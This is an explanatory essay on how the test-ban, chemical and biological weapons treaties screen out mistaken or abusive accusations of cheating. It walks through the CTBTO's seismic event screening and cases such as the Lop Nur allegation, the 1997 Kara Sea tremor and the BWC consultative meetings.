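# How treaties screen out frivolous and mistaken accusations of non-compliance

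## What a screen is for and the two mistakes it can make

Arms control treaties ban or limit weapons, and many let any member government accuse another of cheating and ask for an inspection. Negotiators usually put one or more steps between an accusation and its consequences to stop mistaken or malicious charges. Each such step is a screen, which can be a technical check, a duty to hear the suspected state first, or a vote. The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996 (CTBT), which bans every nuclear explosion, and the Chemical Weapons Convention (CWC) both contain several screens.

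A dispute that began in early 2026 shows the kind of accusation that screens have to deal with. On 6 February 2026 Thomas DiNanno, the US undersecretary of state for arms control, told a disarmament conference in Geneva that China had carried out a nuclear test on 22 June 2020. Seismic stations had recorded two tiny tremors that day, 12 seconds apart, in the wider region of Lop Nur in western China, where China used to test nuclear weapons. DiNanno also alleged that China had hidden its testing by decoupling, which means setting off the bomb in a large underground cavity to muffle the shock. *U.S. Accuses China of Nuclear Test, Preparations* (Liang 2026) reports that China's foreign ministry called the charge groundless and a pretext for the United States to resume its own tests.

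The seismic evidence is too thin to settle whether the American accusation is true. The CTBTO, the Vienna organisation that runs the test ban's monitoring network, at first stated only that its stations had detected nothing consistent with a nuclear test. Eleven days later it gave details of the two tremors and explained that the network can identify nuclear tests of about 500 tonnes of TNT equivalent or more (CTBTO, 2026). The tremors were far below that level, so nobody could assess their cause with confidence from the network's data alone. JIIA's *Allegations of a Chinese Nuclear Test* (2026), a comment from a Japanese institute of international affairs, puts the published coordinates well over 100 kilometres from the test site. That distance counts against the accusation, though perhaps only slightly, because the location is uncertain. NORSAR, a Norwegian seismology foundation that found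 a signal independently, warned that it could not locate the source precisely and would neither confirm nor refute the American claim.

If the CTBT were in force, a member could have asked for an on-site inspection, a search of the area for evidence of a nuclear explosion. By the CTBTO's count in February 2026, 187 states had signed the treaty and 178 had ratified it. But it takes effect only once all 44 states on an annexed list have ratified it, and nine of them had not. The United States, Russia and China are among the states refusing to ratify (Lederer 2026, *UN spotlights nuclear weapon states' refusal to ratify test ban treaty*). No government has therefore ever used the CTBT's screen on inspections.

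The CWC has been in force since 1997, and the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) carries it out. Its most intrusive tool is the challenge inspection, a short-notice inspection of any site in another member state. According to the OPCW's *Update on the Technical Secretariat's Readiness to Conduct a Challenge Inspection* (2025), no member had requested one by July 2025. Members with suspicions have used other means. The OPCW has run ad hoc operations in Syria, Ukraine, the United Kingdom and elsewhere. The OPCW's *Circulation of Note Verbale No. 2026-0164524* (2026) records that five European governments filed a formal request for clarification in March 2026 and that Russia replied eight days later. The lack of abusive challenge inspections doesn't prove that the CWC's screen works, because no request has ever tested the vote that can stop one.

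### Who decides, and in what order

Under both treaties, the accuser and the accused are governments, and the treaty organisation has the same three bodies. The Technical Secretariat is the permanent staff, led by a Director-General. The Executive Council is a smaller group of member governments that the full membership elects; the CTBT's would have 51 seats, divided among six regions. The conference of all member states, in which each state has one vote, ranks above the Council. In the CTBTO's text of the treaty, the conference meets every year, appoints the Director-General and decides on penalties, and the staff may not take instructions from any government.

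Officials generally gather the facts and governments judge them. The CTBT takes this division furthest. In *Enforcing the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty*, a study for the London research group VERTIC, Chalmers and Wingo (2024) explain that the treaty's data centre would send members both raw and analysed monitoring data and leave them to decide whether an event broke the treaty. They add that the CWC's secretariat plays a larger part in day-to-day compliance checks. Even so, the OPCW's head told the council in October 2025 that the secretariat cannot open an investigation on its own initiative (OPCW, *Opening Statement by the Director-General to the 110th Session*, 2025). So under either treaty, an alarm can lead to an inspection only if a government takes it up.

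Suppose the CTBT had been in force in June 2020, with the United States and China both members. The chain from signal to penalty would have run like this:

1. **Signal.** Monitoring stations record the tremors. So might a state's own tools, such as satellites and seismic stations, which the treaty calls national technical means.
2. **Suspicion.** American analysts think the tremors could be a test. Washington may ask Beijing for an explanation, directly or through the council, and Beijing has 48 hours to answer.
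3. **Request.** Washington asks for an inspection and submits its evidence. The Director-General informs Beijing within six hours, checks that the request contains the required information, and asks Beijing for its account, due within 72 hours. The council then votes.
4. **Inspection.** If the council approves, a team searches the area. Its job is to clarify whether a nuclear explosion took place and to collect facts that might identify who was responsible.
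5. **Finding.** The team reports facts. The council considers whether China broke the treaty, and also whether the United States abused its right to ask.
6. **Penalty.** The conference may suspend a violator's rights under the treaty or recommend collective measures to the members. It can also take the case to the United Nations, as can the council if the matter is urgent.

The Chemical Weapons Convention has the same order of steps but different deadlines. Under Article IX, *Consultations, Cooperation and Fact-Finding*, a suspected state has ten days to answer a request for clarification. Once a member demands a challenge inspection, the accused state may get as little as 12 hours' notice before the team reaches its border, and the council's discussions must not delay the inspection.

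An accusation can end at any of these links, often without a vote, because the accused gives a convincing explanation or the accuser withdraws. But a treaty's screen governs only the consequences that the treaty itself provides, so it cannot stop a government from acting outside the treaty. In July 2026 the United States imposed further sanctions on Sudan over the alleged use of chemical weapons in 2024, including a ban on flights to and from the United States by airlines owned by Sudan's government. Sudan denies the allegation, and Washington was still calling for more investigation when it imposed the sanctions, according to Flatoff (2026) in *U.S. Doubles Down on Alleged Sudanese Chemical Weapons Use*.

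### Mistakes, carelessness and abuse

Accusations go wrong in different ways, and the remedy for one can be useless or harmful against another.

The most forgivable bad accusation is the honest mistake, in which a government sees a real signal, reasons sensibly about it and is wrong. On 30 September 2026 the US National Nuclear Security Administration set off chemical explosives underground to improve the detection of small nuclear tests (The Straits Times, *US says it conducted experiment aimed at improving ability to detect nuclear blast*, 2026). A foreign seismologist who picked up such a blast could correctly identify it as man-made and still be wrong to suspect a bomb. The CTBT helps prevent such mistakes by inviting members to announce non-nuclear explosions that others might confuse with a test, and a prompt explanation afterwards can also clear up the confusion. Punishing honest mistakes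 would do harm because it would lead governments to keep some well-founded suspicions to themselves.

A careless charge comes from a government that has not checked its evidence and relies on, say, a rumour or a single ambiguous reading. The obvious remedy is to require supporting evidence. Both treaties oblige the accuser to submit it and have the Director-General check the request against a list of requirements. Under the CTBT, the request must also be based on data from the monitoring network, technical information from national technical means, or both.

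Some accusations are deliberate abuse. The accuser may want to see inside a military base or a rival's chemical plant, tie an adversary down, or get a headline. Evidence requirements are weak protection against this, because a state with good satellites and seismologists can build a plausible case around almost any ambiguous event. According to *Article IV*, a Federation of American Scientists commentary on the CTBT's verification rules, some of the treaty's negotiators argued that states with superior monitoring tools would use them in a discriminatory way. They wanted such information kept out of inspection requests, but they lost the argument. The remaining remedies are limits on what inspectors may see, a vote by other governments, and penalties for the accuser afterwards. The CWC's council considers whether an abuser should bear some of the cost of the inspection, and its CTBT counterpart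 could suspend a state's right to request one.

The treaties' wording only partly follows these distinctions. The CWC lets its council stop a request that is "frivolous, abusive or clearly beyond the scope" of the convention, and the CTBT requires members to refrain from "unfounded or abusive" requests. These terms cover both carelessness and malice. They should not cover an honest, well-documented mistake, though a council hostile to the accuser could apply them to one anyway.

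The cases are hard to tell apart because motive is mostly invisible. China says Washington made up the 2026 accusation. There is some reason to suspect a motive. President Trump had announced in October 2025 that the United States would resume nuclear testing "on an equal basis" with others, and Liang notes that DiNanno brought up this announcement immediately before turning to the alleged Chinese tests. But none of that bears on whether a bomb went off in June 2020. A hostile accuser can be right, so a screen based only on motive will sometimes reject a true charge.

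### False alarms and missed violations

A screen can make two kinds of mistake. The first is to let through an accusation based on a false alarm, which is a signal of a violation where there was none. A government that acts on a false alarm in good faith makes a mistaken accusation, and if the screen lets it through, inspectors will look for a violation that never happened. The second is to contribute to a missed violation, which is a real violation that nobody detects or that a screen stops from being pursued. If the stations record a real test but the council refuses the inspection, the violation still counts as missed.

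Kitov (2026), in *An example of regional seismicity recovery on June 22, 2020*, gives three possible explanations for the CTBTO's initial finding of nothing suspicious on that date: an explosion was too small for the network to detect, the data centre overlooked an explosion, or there was no explosion. In the first two cases a violation went undetected, and in the third the American claim is false. The available evidence is consistent with all three.

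A stricter screen trades one error for the other. NORSAR found that the signal had strong compressional waves compared with its shear waves, which can point to an explosion. Natural earthquakes sometimes produce the same pattern, especially when only one good station has recorded it. A council that approves an inspection whenever it sees this pattern will catch some small tests, but it will also send inspectors to the sites of earthquakes. If the council instead requires clear readings from several stations, it will avoid most of the pointless inspections, but it will also fail to inspect tests small enough to register clearly at only one station. As long as earthquakes and small explosions look alike in the data, changing the rule cannot reduce both errors at once.

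Better evidence can reduce both mistakes. Recordings of past explosions at a known test site may let analysts recognise new ones there as small as a few tons, according to a 2020 report from Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory that Liang cites. But a violator can also make a test harder to detect. Liang cites a 2012 study by the US National Academies of Sciences, which found that decoupling in rock could shrink a test's apparent yield by a factor of 20 to 40. A 400-ton explosion would then look like one of 10 to 20 tons, far below what the network can reliably identify. A violator who knows how much evidence the council demands can try to keep the evidence just below that level.

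How much a missed violation matters depends on its size. According to the same study, tests under 100 tons could help with safety checks and simple low-yield weapons, while tests between 100 tons and a kiloton could help a state improve its weapon designs. Chalmers and Wingo point out that a small nuclear explosion violates the CTBT as much as a large one, but they expect governments to care more about violations that give the violator a bigger advantage. A designer who agrees could accept a screen that misses more of the smallest tests. Quantifying that trade-off requires estimates of how common cheating is and how much harm each kind of error does.

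### Why governments want screens, and why they distrust them

When the screen is a vote, it takes one of two forms. Under an approval vote, or "green light", an inspection happens only if enough council members vote for it. The CTBT requires 30 votes out of 51. Under a blocking vote, or "red light", an inspection goes ahead unless enough council members vote against it. Under the CWC, three-quarters of the council must object within 12 hours to stop an inspection. Abstaining therefore in effect helps the accused in an approval vote and the accuser in a blocking vote.

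Which rule a government prefers probably depends on whether it pictures itself as the accuser or the accused. A government that imagines being inspected may want a strong screen to protect its secrets. A challenge inspection can reach any facility or location, including weapons laboratories and commercial plants that have nothing to do with chemical weapons. Both treaties let the inspected state shield sensitive installations and unrelated confidential information, but a state that doubts those protections has more reason to want a vote. Sovereignty is another reason to want a strong screen, and the CTBT commits its members to verification with "full respect" for it.

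Inspections are also long and expensive. A CTBT team could stay for 60 days, the council could extend that by up to 70 more, and the members would share the organisation's costs. For a sense of scale, about 250 experts from more than 60 countries took part in the CTBTO's field exercise in Namibia in November 2026, according to an interview with the organisation's head in the Russian newspaper Kommersant, *Меня тревожит, когда государства допускают возвращение к ядерным испытаниям* (2026).

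The argument against strong screens is that a cheating state may have allies on the council that votes on inspections. Syria under Bashar al-Assad is the standard example. When his government refused a visa to a member of an OPCW inspection team, Western states demanded access, and the United States accused Russia of obstructing efforts to hold Syria accountable, as Asharq Al-Awsat's *US Accuses Russia of 'Obstructing' Syrian Regime's Accountability* reports. That accusation came from a rival and shows only how Washington saw Russia's conduct. Still, a council member that wants to protect an ally can vote against an inspection without any evidence and describe its vote as caution.

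The same problem arises after an investigation ends. An OPCW investigation found that Syria had attacked a rebel-held village with sarin and chlorine in 2017, but the finding carried no automatic penalty. Member governments still had to decide whether to impose one, and France had to propose it. Oman Observer's *Syria faces sanctions at chemical weapons watchdog* described the proposed penalty, suspending Syria's rights and privileges, including its vote, as unprecedented.

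## Sorting automatic detections before anyone is accused

The test ban treaty's first screen is technical and comes well before any council vote. It runs every day, even though the treaty is not in force. Computers and seismologists in Vienna sort through the world's tremors and discard many events that could otherwise lead a government to make a mistaken accusation.

The recordings come from the International Monitoring System, which had 307 certified facilities out of a planned 337, according to CTBTO figures from February 2026. Seismic stations record waves in the ground, hydroacoustic stations record sound in the oceans, and infrasound stations record very low-frequency sound in the air. Radionuclide stations test the air for radioactive particles and gases. According to the Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty Organization (CTBTO)* (2015), only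 radionuclide monitoring can prove that an explosion was nuclear. But the radioactive products of an underground test may stay underground, so the evidence for a small buried explosion may be purely seismic.

### From ground motion to a reviewed bulletin

The CTBTO's International Data Centre turns the recordings into lists of events. Software first examines each station's data separately. For seismic data, it compares the average shaking over about one second with the average over about a minute. When the ratio passes a set threshold, it logs the signal's time, size and direction. The software then has the harder task of working out which signals at different stations came from the same source, on days that typically bring more than 100 earthquakes.

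Software produces three lists of detected events before anyone reviews the data. According to CTBTO's *Waveform data processing and analysis*, the first is ready within an hour. It uses data from the hydroacoustic stations and the primary seismic stations, which transmit continuously. The software then requests recordings from auxiliary seismic stations, adds the slower infrasound data and produces a second list within four hours. A third list, which includes late data, follows within six hours.

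Analysts then check every event on the third list. They delete events that never happened, correct locations and move signals that the software has attached to the wrong event. The software also sometimes merges two events into one or splits one into two. Analysts search the recordings for events that it missed as well. The result is the Reviewed Event Bulletin. Qorbani, Wang and colleagues, in *25 Years of Seismic, Hydroacoustic, and Infrasound Data Analysis at the CTBTO*, say the target for the bulletin is currently ten days and will be two days once the treaty is in force. They also estimate that at least a fifth of the analysts' workload exceeds the unit's capacity, so the centre often needs two outside helpers. Meeting the two-day target would presumably require more analysts, better software or both.

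An event enters the bulletin only if at least three primary stations recorded it and its score is above 4.6. The score is a weighted sum of the usable measurements. A first arrival time at a seismic station counts for 1.0, and direction and speed count for less. This rule keeps out poorly recorded events, including real ones. Between June 1999 and May 2023, the software listed 1.27 million events. Analysts saved 945,000, but only 760,000 entered the bulletin.

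Those totals understate how much the analysts change, because their additions partly cancel out their deletions. The CTBTO says review cuts the number of events by about half. Ali and Alamneh, in *Evaluating the Contribution of Scanning Processes to the International Data Centre*, put the events that analysts add by searching the recordings at 17 to 21%, most of them below magnitude 4. Kitov gives human work a larger role, with only about 60% of the events in the bulletin growing out of the automatic list. The figures are roughly compatible if some of the difference comes from what each source counts as an addition. For every 100 automatic events, the bulletin contains about 60. If between a fifth and two-fifths of those 60 did not come from the automatic list, only 36 to 48 of the original 100 survived. If a treaty let the six-hour list trigger consequences by itself, most of the entries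 that could trigger them would later fail review.

Analysts can also disagree with one another. Saragiotis, Fernando and colleagues describe a September 2024 check for this, which compared three days of the bulletin with an independent baseline from several weeks later. To pass, the bulletin had to contain at least 98% of the baseline's events, and no more than 4% of the bulletin's events could be missing from the baseline.

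### What machine learning has changed

The software makes many of its mistakes because it uses data only from stations that detected something. Human analysts also consider the stations that recorded nothing. If the supposed event should have shaken one of them, they count that as evidence that the event is false. *Expert-Guided Class-Conditional Goodness-of-Fit Scores for Interpretable Classification with Informative Missingness* (2026) proposes training a classifier to use this evidence too, with analysts' past decisions as the labels. In its dataset, analysts had rejected more than 58% of the automatic events.

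A tool called NET-VISA already uses the silent stations by estimating which set of events would best explain both the signals that stations detected and the ones they did not. Analysts have used it since January 2018 to look for missed events. In the 1,200 days after its introduction, they saved 4.6% more events than before, or about seven more a day. This comparison cannot rule out other causes, but a general rise in seismic activity is an unlikely explanation because the ordinary automatic list did not grow over the same time.

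NET-VISA's record on false alarms is less clear. Its automatic list for that period had about 223,000 events, compared with 196,000 on the ordinary list, and analysts saved about 160,000 in the end. NET-VISA seems to have helped more with missed events than with false ones. Ali and Alamneh still recommend adding it to the automatic stage so that analysts have fewer events to find by hand.

Another method, waveform cross-correlation, compares new recordings with those of a known past event. Two events close together produce similar wave shapes at the same station, so the software can detect a weak event near the known one even when ordinary detection would miss it. *Seismic noise suppression* (2026) reports that the method found 50 to 100% more bulletin-quality events than the official bulletin contained. Kitov gives 50 to 70%. Both figures come from experiments dating back to the mid-2010s,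 and the bulletin still omits these extra events.

When the recording station is fairly near, the method needs a past event within several kilometres of the new one. It is therefore strongest at old test sites and busy mines, and weakest where a violator has dug a new site in a seismically quiet area. Every extra event also needs an analyst's time, which the centre is already short of.

### Which events the computer clears

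Once the reviewed bulletin is out, software checks its events for signs of natural origin. The simplest sign is depth. Many earthquakes occur deeper than anyone could set off a bomb, so an event that deep cannot be a test. The software also compares the magnitude of an event's body waves, which travel through the Earth's interior, with the magnitude of its surface waves. An explosion usually makes weaker surface waves than an earthquake with body waves of similar size. For events at sea, underwater sound can help rule out an explosion in the water.

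Each of these tests produces a score, and a single positive score is enough to clear an event. Villagrán, Mialle and Graham, in *Statistical Comparison between the SSEB and the REB*, set out the rule and the shares to expect, based on the years 2012 to 2024:

| Category | Rule | Share of reviewed events |
|---|---|---|
| Screened out | At least one score is positive | 32% |
| Not screened out | The software has at least one score, and none is positive | 14% |
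| Insufficient data | The software cannot calculate any score | 19% |
| Not considered | Body-wave magnitude is below 3.5 | 35% |

Only the first group is removed from the list. The reviewed bulletin has contained 34,000 to 39,000 events in almost every year since 2009, with 34,849 in 2024. At that rate, about 24,000 events a year, or 65 a day, remain on the centre's "screened" bulletin. The software tested nearly 5,000 of these and could not clear them. The rest remain because it had no usable test result for them.

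The CTBTO calls the remaining events potentially suspicious, but 65 a day is too many for the list to work as an alarm, and few governments seem to use it that way. Villagrán and colleagues count 117 subscriptions to the reviewed bulletin and only 15 to the screened one, and note that the centre's training courses for national analysts do not cover the screening step.

Member governments have chosen to keep the screen this cautious. The centre also calculates the ratio of compressional waves to shear waves, the clue that NORSAR found in the Lop Nur signal. The CTBTO's public description lists this ratio among the screening criteria, but Villagrán and colleagues explain that a working group of member states decided against using it because it feared the ratio might screen out a real explosion. One positive score is enough to remove an event from the list, so adding a test can only remove more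 events.

The centre's three-station rule drops small events and so risks missing violations, while its screening criteria keep almost anything doubtful and leave governments to sort out the false alarms.

Neither filter does much with the events a careful violator would produce. As magnitude rises, the share of events that the software can clear goes from 45% to 95%, so the criteria work best on tremors that are too large to hide anyway. A common formula for explosions in hard rock gives some idea of what the 3.5 cut-off means:

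magnitude = 4.45 + 0.75 × log₁₀(yield in kilotons)

This formula equates magnitude 3.5 with a little over 50 tonnes of TNT. The real figure depends on the rock, and a bomb exploded in a cavity could be much bigger without producing a stronger signal. Kitov thinks a cavity about 20 metres in radius could hide a test of roughly one kiloton from the seismic network, although radioactive gas might still escape through cracks.

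### Why the centre gives no verdict

The data centre may not say whether a state has cheated, even when the signal is clear. According to the US government's article-by-article analysis of the treaty, which the Federation of American Scientists hosts online, neither the centre nor the rest of the Technical Secretariat may state or recommend a conclusion about a member's compliance. The US National Academies' *The Comprehensive Nuclear Test Ban Treaty* (2012) says that the CTBTO detects and locates events, while the treaty leaves it to member states alone to identify what caused them.

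This restraint has a scientific basis. Chalmers and Wingo quote a British government position that no remote method can show unambiguously that an underground event was both man-made and nuclear. It probably has a political advantage too. The governments that host the monitoring stations also own and operate them, and a centre that publicly accused one of them of cheating might find it harder to get that government's data. The centre is more likely to remain a source that both sides accept if it supplies the same recordings to everyone and accuses nobody.

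The drawback is that governments with very different abilities have to make the judgement. The United States can combine the shared data with its own largely classified monitoring, but many other states have few or no specialists. The CTBTO helps by encouraging each state to set up a national data centre and by offering software and training, but even with this help a small ministry will have less expertise than American or Russian seismologists.

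Classified evidence widens the gap. Chalmers and Wingo point out that an accuser may withhold what its own systems have found for fear of revealing how they work. If it does share the evidence, other governments may not understand or trust it. A council member without its own analysts then has to decide largely on the basis of whom it believes, and alliances are likely to matter more if the accuser goes on to request an inspection. Independent institutes can narrow the gap by publishing their analysis, and outside seismologists did much of the analysis in both of the disputes below.

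### The Kara Sea, 1997

On 16 August 1997, before the Vienna centre began its daily bulletins, seismic stations in northern Europe recorded a tremor of about magnitude 3.5 near Novaya Zemlya, the Arctic archipelago where Russia has its nuclear test site. US intelligence agencies had already noticed activity at the site, and American officials at first linked the tremor to it. Washington asked Moscow for an explanation, and Russia replied that the tremor was an earthquake. Newspapers reported the American suspicion within two weeks.

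More careful analysis placed the source under the Kara Sea, more than 100 kilometres from the test site. Seismologists also found that a weaker tremor, which looked like an aftershock, had occurred in about the same place some four hours after the first. In November a panel of outside experts convened by the CIA concluded that the event was not nuclear and was almost certainly unrelated to the activity at the site.

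The instruments had worked. The mistake came from combining a rough location with an existing suspicion. The two clues were unrelated and each was weak alone, but they seemed to confirm each other. Better analysis of the seismic record, much of it by scientists outside government, corrected the mistake after nearly three months. An inspection team sent in the first two weeks would have gone to the wrong place.

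### Lop Nur, June 2020

Washington also already suspected China of secret testing before it made its 2026 accusation. SWP's *China's Secret Nuclear Tests*, an analysis from a German foreign-policy institute, notes that American compliance reports have suggested since 2019 that China and Russia were probably testing in secret. The seismic evidence is weaker than it was in 1997. Christopher Yeaw, an assistant secretary of state, put the June 2020 event at magnitude 2.75. Al Arabiya's *US reveals new details of alleged Chinese nuclear test* (2026) reports that the recording at the centre of the dispute comes from a single station, PS23 in Kazakhstan. The station is about 720 kilometres from Lop Nur.

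The data centre's ordinary procedure had not flagged the two tremors, which came at 9:18 UTC, as suspicious. Kitov found only one event in the reviewed bulletin for the region that day, and it came 80 minutes later. He considers that event, at magnitude 3.87, too strong to be mistaken for a hidden test. It is almost certainly the same earthquake that the US Geological Survey put at magnitude 4.1, and CSIS's *Satellite Imagery Analysis of China’s Alleged 2020 Nuclear Test at Lop Nur* places that earthquake about 200 kilometres from the test site. The 9:18 tremors are not in the bulletin. Only one station recorded the signal well, so it could hardly have met the three-station rule, and its magnitude of 2.75 would have put it below the screening cut-off anyway.

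Kitov also ran cross-correlation on three days of recordings from the region and found 30 candidate events, 12 of them on 22 June. He thinks most came from mining and other industry because of their timing. But he did not have the exact time of the alleged test, and no analyst had reviewed the candidates, so the results don't confirm the American claim and are at most weak evidence against it.

Yeaw was far more confident, saying in February 2026 that there was "very little possibility that it is anything other than an explosion", and a single one, according to OPB's *U.S. releases new details on alleged secret Chinese nuclear test* (2026). The published locations do not support that much certainty. The CTBTO's coordinates for the two tremors are almost 60 kilometres apart. If both are right, one explosion cannot explain both tremors. More likely, the locations are off by tens of kilometres,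 which would equally weaken the argument that the source was too far from the test site to be a test and the claim that it was at the site.

NORSAR's reading of the wave ratio is some evidence for Yeaw's view. But member states had considered this kind of ratio too risky for the data centre to use in clearing events. They were worried about clearing an explosion by mistake, whereas the danger here is suspecting that an earthquake was an explosion.

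The size of the signal doesn't settle the question either. By the hard-rock formula above, magnitude 2.75 corresponds to about five tonnes of TNT. If China had muffled the blast by a factor of 20 to 40, the true yield would have been about 100 to 200 tonnes, which is in the range that Washington alleges. The signal is therefore about the right size for the American account if its claim about muffling is right, but also for a modest chemical blast or a very small earthquake. CSIS checked satellite images of the test site for other evidence and found nothing that supported or disproved the charge.

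The CTBTO's two public statements show how hard it is for a technical body to comment without seeming to judge. In the first, the CTBTO (2026) said that more detailed analysis had not changed its finding that nothing was consistent with a nuclear test, which many readers could have taken for an acquittal. The second disclosed the tremors. The statements are compatible, because a signal can be too weak to match the pattern of a nuclear test and also too weak to rule one out. But the second shows much more clearly how little the CTBTO could tell from its network's data, and the organisation would have done better to start with it.

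China denied the charge, and according to Liang, its foreign ministry spokesman also urged the United States to renew the commitment of the five recognised nuclear-weapon states not to test. A denial was to be expected whether or not China had tested. An explanation that others could check, such as the records of a mine blast at 9:18, would be more convincing. So would a prompt inspection, since Chalmers and Wingo consider it highly likely that inspectors would find evidence of a nuclear explosion above about 100 tons. Because the treaty is not in force, no government can use it to demand such an explanation or inspection.

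## Asking the suspected state to explain itself first

The easiest way to find out what caused a suspicious tremor is to ask the government of the country where it happened. Treaties call this step consultation and clarification. It works best when the accusation is an honest mistake, because an innocent government often knows what happened and wants to explain it.

An answer does little to resolve a suspicion if the accuser cannot check it. In 1997 Russia correctly said that a tremor in the Kara Sea was not a nuclear test, but this did not end American suspicion, and a government hiding a test would have given the same answer.

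### Routes and deadlines

The nuclear and chemical treaties set deadlines for the suspected state's reply, but the Biological Weapons Convention (BWC), which bans germ and toxin weapons, relies on meetings.

| | CTBT | CWC | BWC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reply to a direct question | 48 hours | 10 days | No deadline |
| Question through the treaty's institutions | Up to 96 hours: 24 for the council to forward it, 48 for the reply, 24 to pass the reply back | Up to 12 days: 24 hours, 10 days, 24 hours | A consultative meeting of members within 60 days of a request |
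| If the reply does not satisfy the accuser | Further questions, then a special council meeting | Further questions, an optional expert group, then a special council session | A complaint to the UN Security Council |

The routes differ in privacy as well as speed. Two governments that write to each other directly can keep the exchange private, but under both the CTBT and the CWC, the council must tell every member about any question sent through it. A CTBT member can also ask the Director-General for relevant information that the Technical Secretariat holds, or ask the data centre for an expert analysis of a particular event.

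Under Article IX of the Chemical Weapons Convention, the suspected state's reply must contain enough information to answer the doubt and explain how that information resolves it. If the reply is inadequate, the council can have the Director-General set up a group of experts to examine the available data and report the facts. If the doubt is not resolved within 60 days, or if the matter is urgent, the accuser can ask for a special session of the conference of all members. A state under suspicion can also ask the council to clarify its own case, which lets an innocent government answer a rumour even if nobody has formally accused it.

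Consultation matters most under the BWC, which has no inspectors and no monitoring network. Its members commit to consulting one another about any problem in applying the treaty, a much broader provision than the CTBT's. If consultation fails, the only formal step left is a complaint to the Security Council, where any of the five permanent members can veto an investigation.

### Whether asking should be compulsory

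The CTBT's negotiators disagreed for three years over whether a government should have to ask the suspected state for an explanation before requesting an inspection. Chalmers and Wingo name Israel, India and Pakistan among those that wanted this step to be compulsory, which would have meant fewer hasty inspections. States on this side also wanted a scientific advisory group to assess the suspected state's reply before the council considered any request. Their opponents feared that the talks would drag on while the physical evidence of a test faded. Some delegations proposed allowing the questions and the inspection request to proceed at the same time, and others wanted to drop the section on consultation.

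According to an internal summary from shortly before the talks ended, most delegations would accept a compulsory exchange as long as it did not unduly delay the council or the inspectors. Only a few insisted that it come before any decision to inspect.

The final wording is softer than even the majority view. Members "should, whenever possible, first make every effort" to resolve a concern among themselves or through the organisation, but this does not affect their right to request an inspection. An accuser may therefore skip this step, though its inspection request must either report the result of asking or explain why it did not ask. Because the council then votes on the request, a poor explanation could lose the accuser votes it needs.

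Nobody has settled what counts as "every effort". In 2002, a working group of CTBT signatories began drafting guidelines and template letters for consultation, but it shelved the work a year later. Without agreed guidelines, an ally of the accused state can always argue that the accuser should have asked again.

The opponents were right to worry about open-ended talks, since an advisory group with no deadline might have taken weeks. They had a weaker case against a single question with a short deadline. Inspectors would look for, among other things, radioactive gases seeping out of the ground. One of these, xenon-133, loses half its radioactivity about every five days. A 48-hour wait would reduce that signal by about a quarter, and a ten-day wait, the CWC's limit, would reduce it by nearly three-quarters. The state could also answer during the 96 hours the council has to decide on an inspection,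 which would add no delay.

Waiting carries a different risk under the CWC, because asking first alerts the suspected state and gives it ten days to clean equipment or move stocks before it has to reply. The CWC has the same "should, whenever possible" wording as the CTBT, so a member can demand a challenge inspection without asking first. Britain told the other members in 2003 that it would do so if a concern was serious and urgent enough.

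### Two public hearings on biological weapons

By 2024 the BWC's members had held only two formal consultative meetings, both about charges against the United States.

Cuba asked for the first in June 1997. Six months earlier it had detected an outbreak of *Thrips palmi*, a tiny crop-damaging insect that it said had never occurred there before. A Cuban airline pilot had reported seeing an American S2R aircraft release a substance over the island a few months before the outbreak. Cuba argued that the size of the insect population suggested the insects had arrived at about the time of the flight, and that the aircraft carried spraying equipment. The United States replied that its pilot had released smoke to make the Cuban crew aware of him. It produced the aircraft's specifications and flight manifest to show that the herbicide tanks would have been full of fuel. It suggested that the insects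 could have come on the wind from the Bahamas or with travellers and goods.

Eighty-one member states attended the meeting in Geneva that August. They then had a month to send in their views, but few offered technical analysis. A group of seven countries, chaired by Britain, later reported that it could not reach a definitive conclusion because the subject was technically complex and too much time had passed. North Korea was the only state to find that the United States had broken the treaty.

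Cuba did not take the matter further. Chalmers and Wingo suspect that the charge was at least partly a political gesture, and airing it in public may have been enough for Cuba. It could equally have been an honest mistake, since the outbreak was real and the pilot had seen the aircraft release something. Members could not tell which it was, because the procedure let them hear both governments but not examine the aircraft or the fields. The procedure did stop a poorly supported charge from going further, but it did not clear the United States.

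Russia called the second meeting in June 2022, four months into its full-scale invasion of Ukraine. It accused Ukraine and the United States of breaking the treaty through Ukrainian laboratories that received Pentagon money under a programme to reduce weapons threats. Russia claimed that one institute held more strains of cholera and anthrax than peaceful work required, and that research on migratory birds and bats had a military purpose. It also cited an American patent for a drone that would release mosquitoes.

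Russia submitted 23 working papers, 13 of them versions of its original questions, along with 184 pages of scanned documents. Before the meeting, the United States had complained that evidence Russia sent it privately was too blurred to read and had asked for better copies, but Russia called the meeting instead. The Americans and Ukrainians did not answer every question, but they covered each area of concern. They brought in scientists and legal advisers, explained the agreements they thought Russia had misread, and pointed to similar Russian research and patents.

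Eighty-nine member states took part but reached no consensus. Russia, China and six other governments declared that Russia's questions remained unresolved. The United States said that declaration had been circulating before the meeting opened, which would mean its signatories had made up their minds without hearing the answers.

Russia then asked the Security Council to investigate. On 2 November 2022 only Russia and China voted for the proposal. The United States, Britain and France voted against it, and the ten other members abstained. A resolution needs nine votes in favour, so this one would have failed even if no member had a veto. That ten members abstained does not mean they found the charge false. The United States can veto any such resolution, so it could also have blocked an investigation into a well-founded charge against it.

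Chalmers and Wingo think the inconclusive meeting hurt Russia's case in New York and reduced interest in its later complaints. If so, the meeting worked as a screen, although a burdensome one. Russia kept repeating the charges at BWC meetings, and in December 2023 the United States declared the consultation "completed and closed".

### The questions about Alexei Navalny

In August 2020 someone poisoned the Russian opposition leader Alexei Navalny with a Novichok nerve agent. Laboratories in Germany, France and Sweden identified the poison, and the OPCW confirmed their finding. On 5 October 2021 Britain, acting for 45 governments, used the CWC's clarification procedure to ask Russia what it had done about the attack, what it had found, what it planned to do next, and whether it would invite OPCW experts to visit.

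Russia did not answer those questions directly. It called the suspicions far-fetched, disputed that anyone had used Novichok, and released confidential correspondence with the OPCW and three European governments. According to Jakob's *Chemical arms control and disarmament*, a chapter in a yearbook by the Stockholm research institute SIPRI, Russia sent back questions about people on Navalny's flight to Berlin, a possible piece of evidence in German custody, the chemical formula of the poison, and video footage from the OPCW's visit to Germany. Russia said it needed this information to decide whether to open a criminal investigation. Germany, France, Sweden and Britain all replied, and each side declared the other's answers insufficient.

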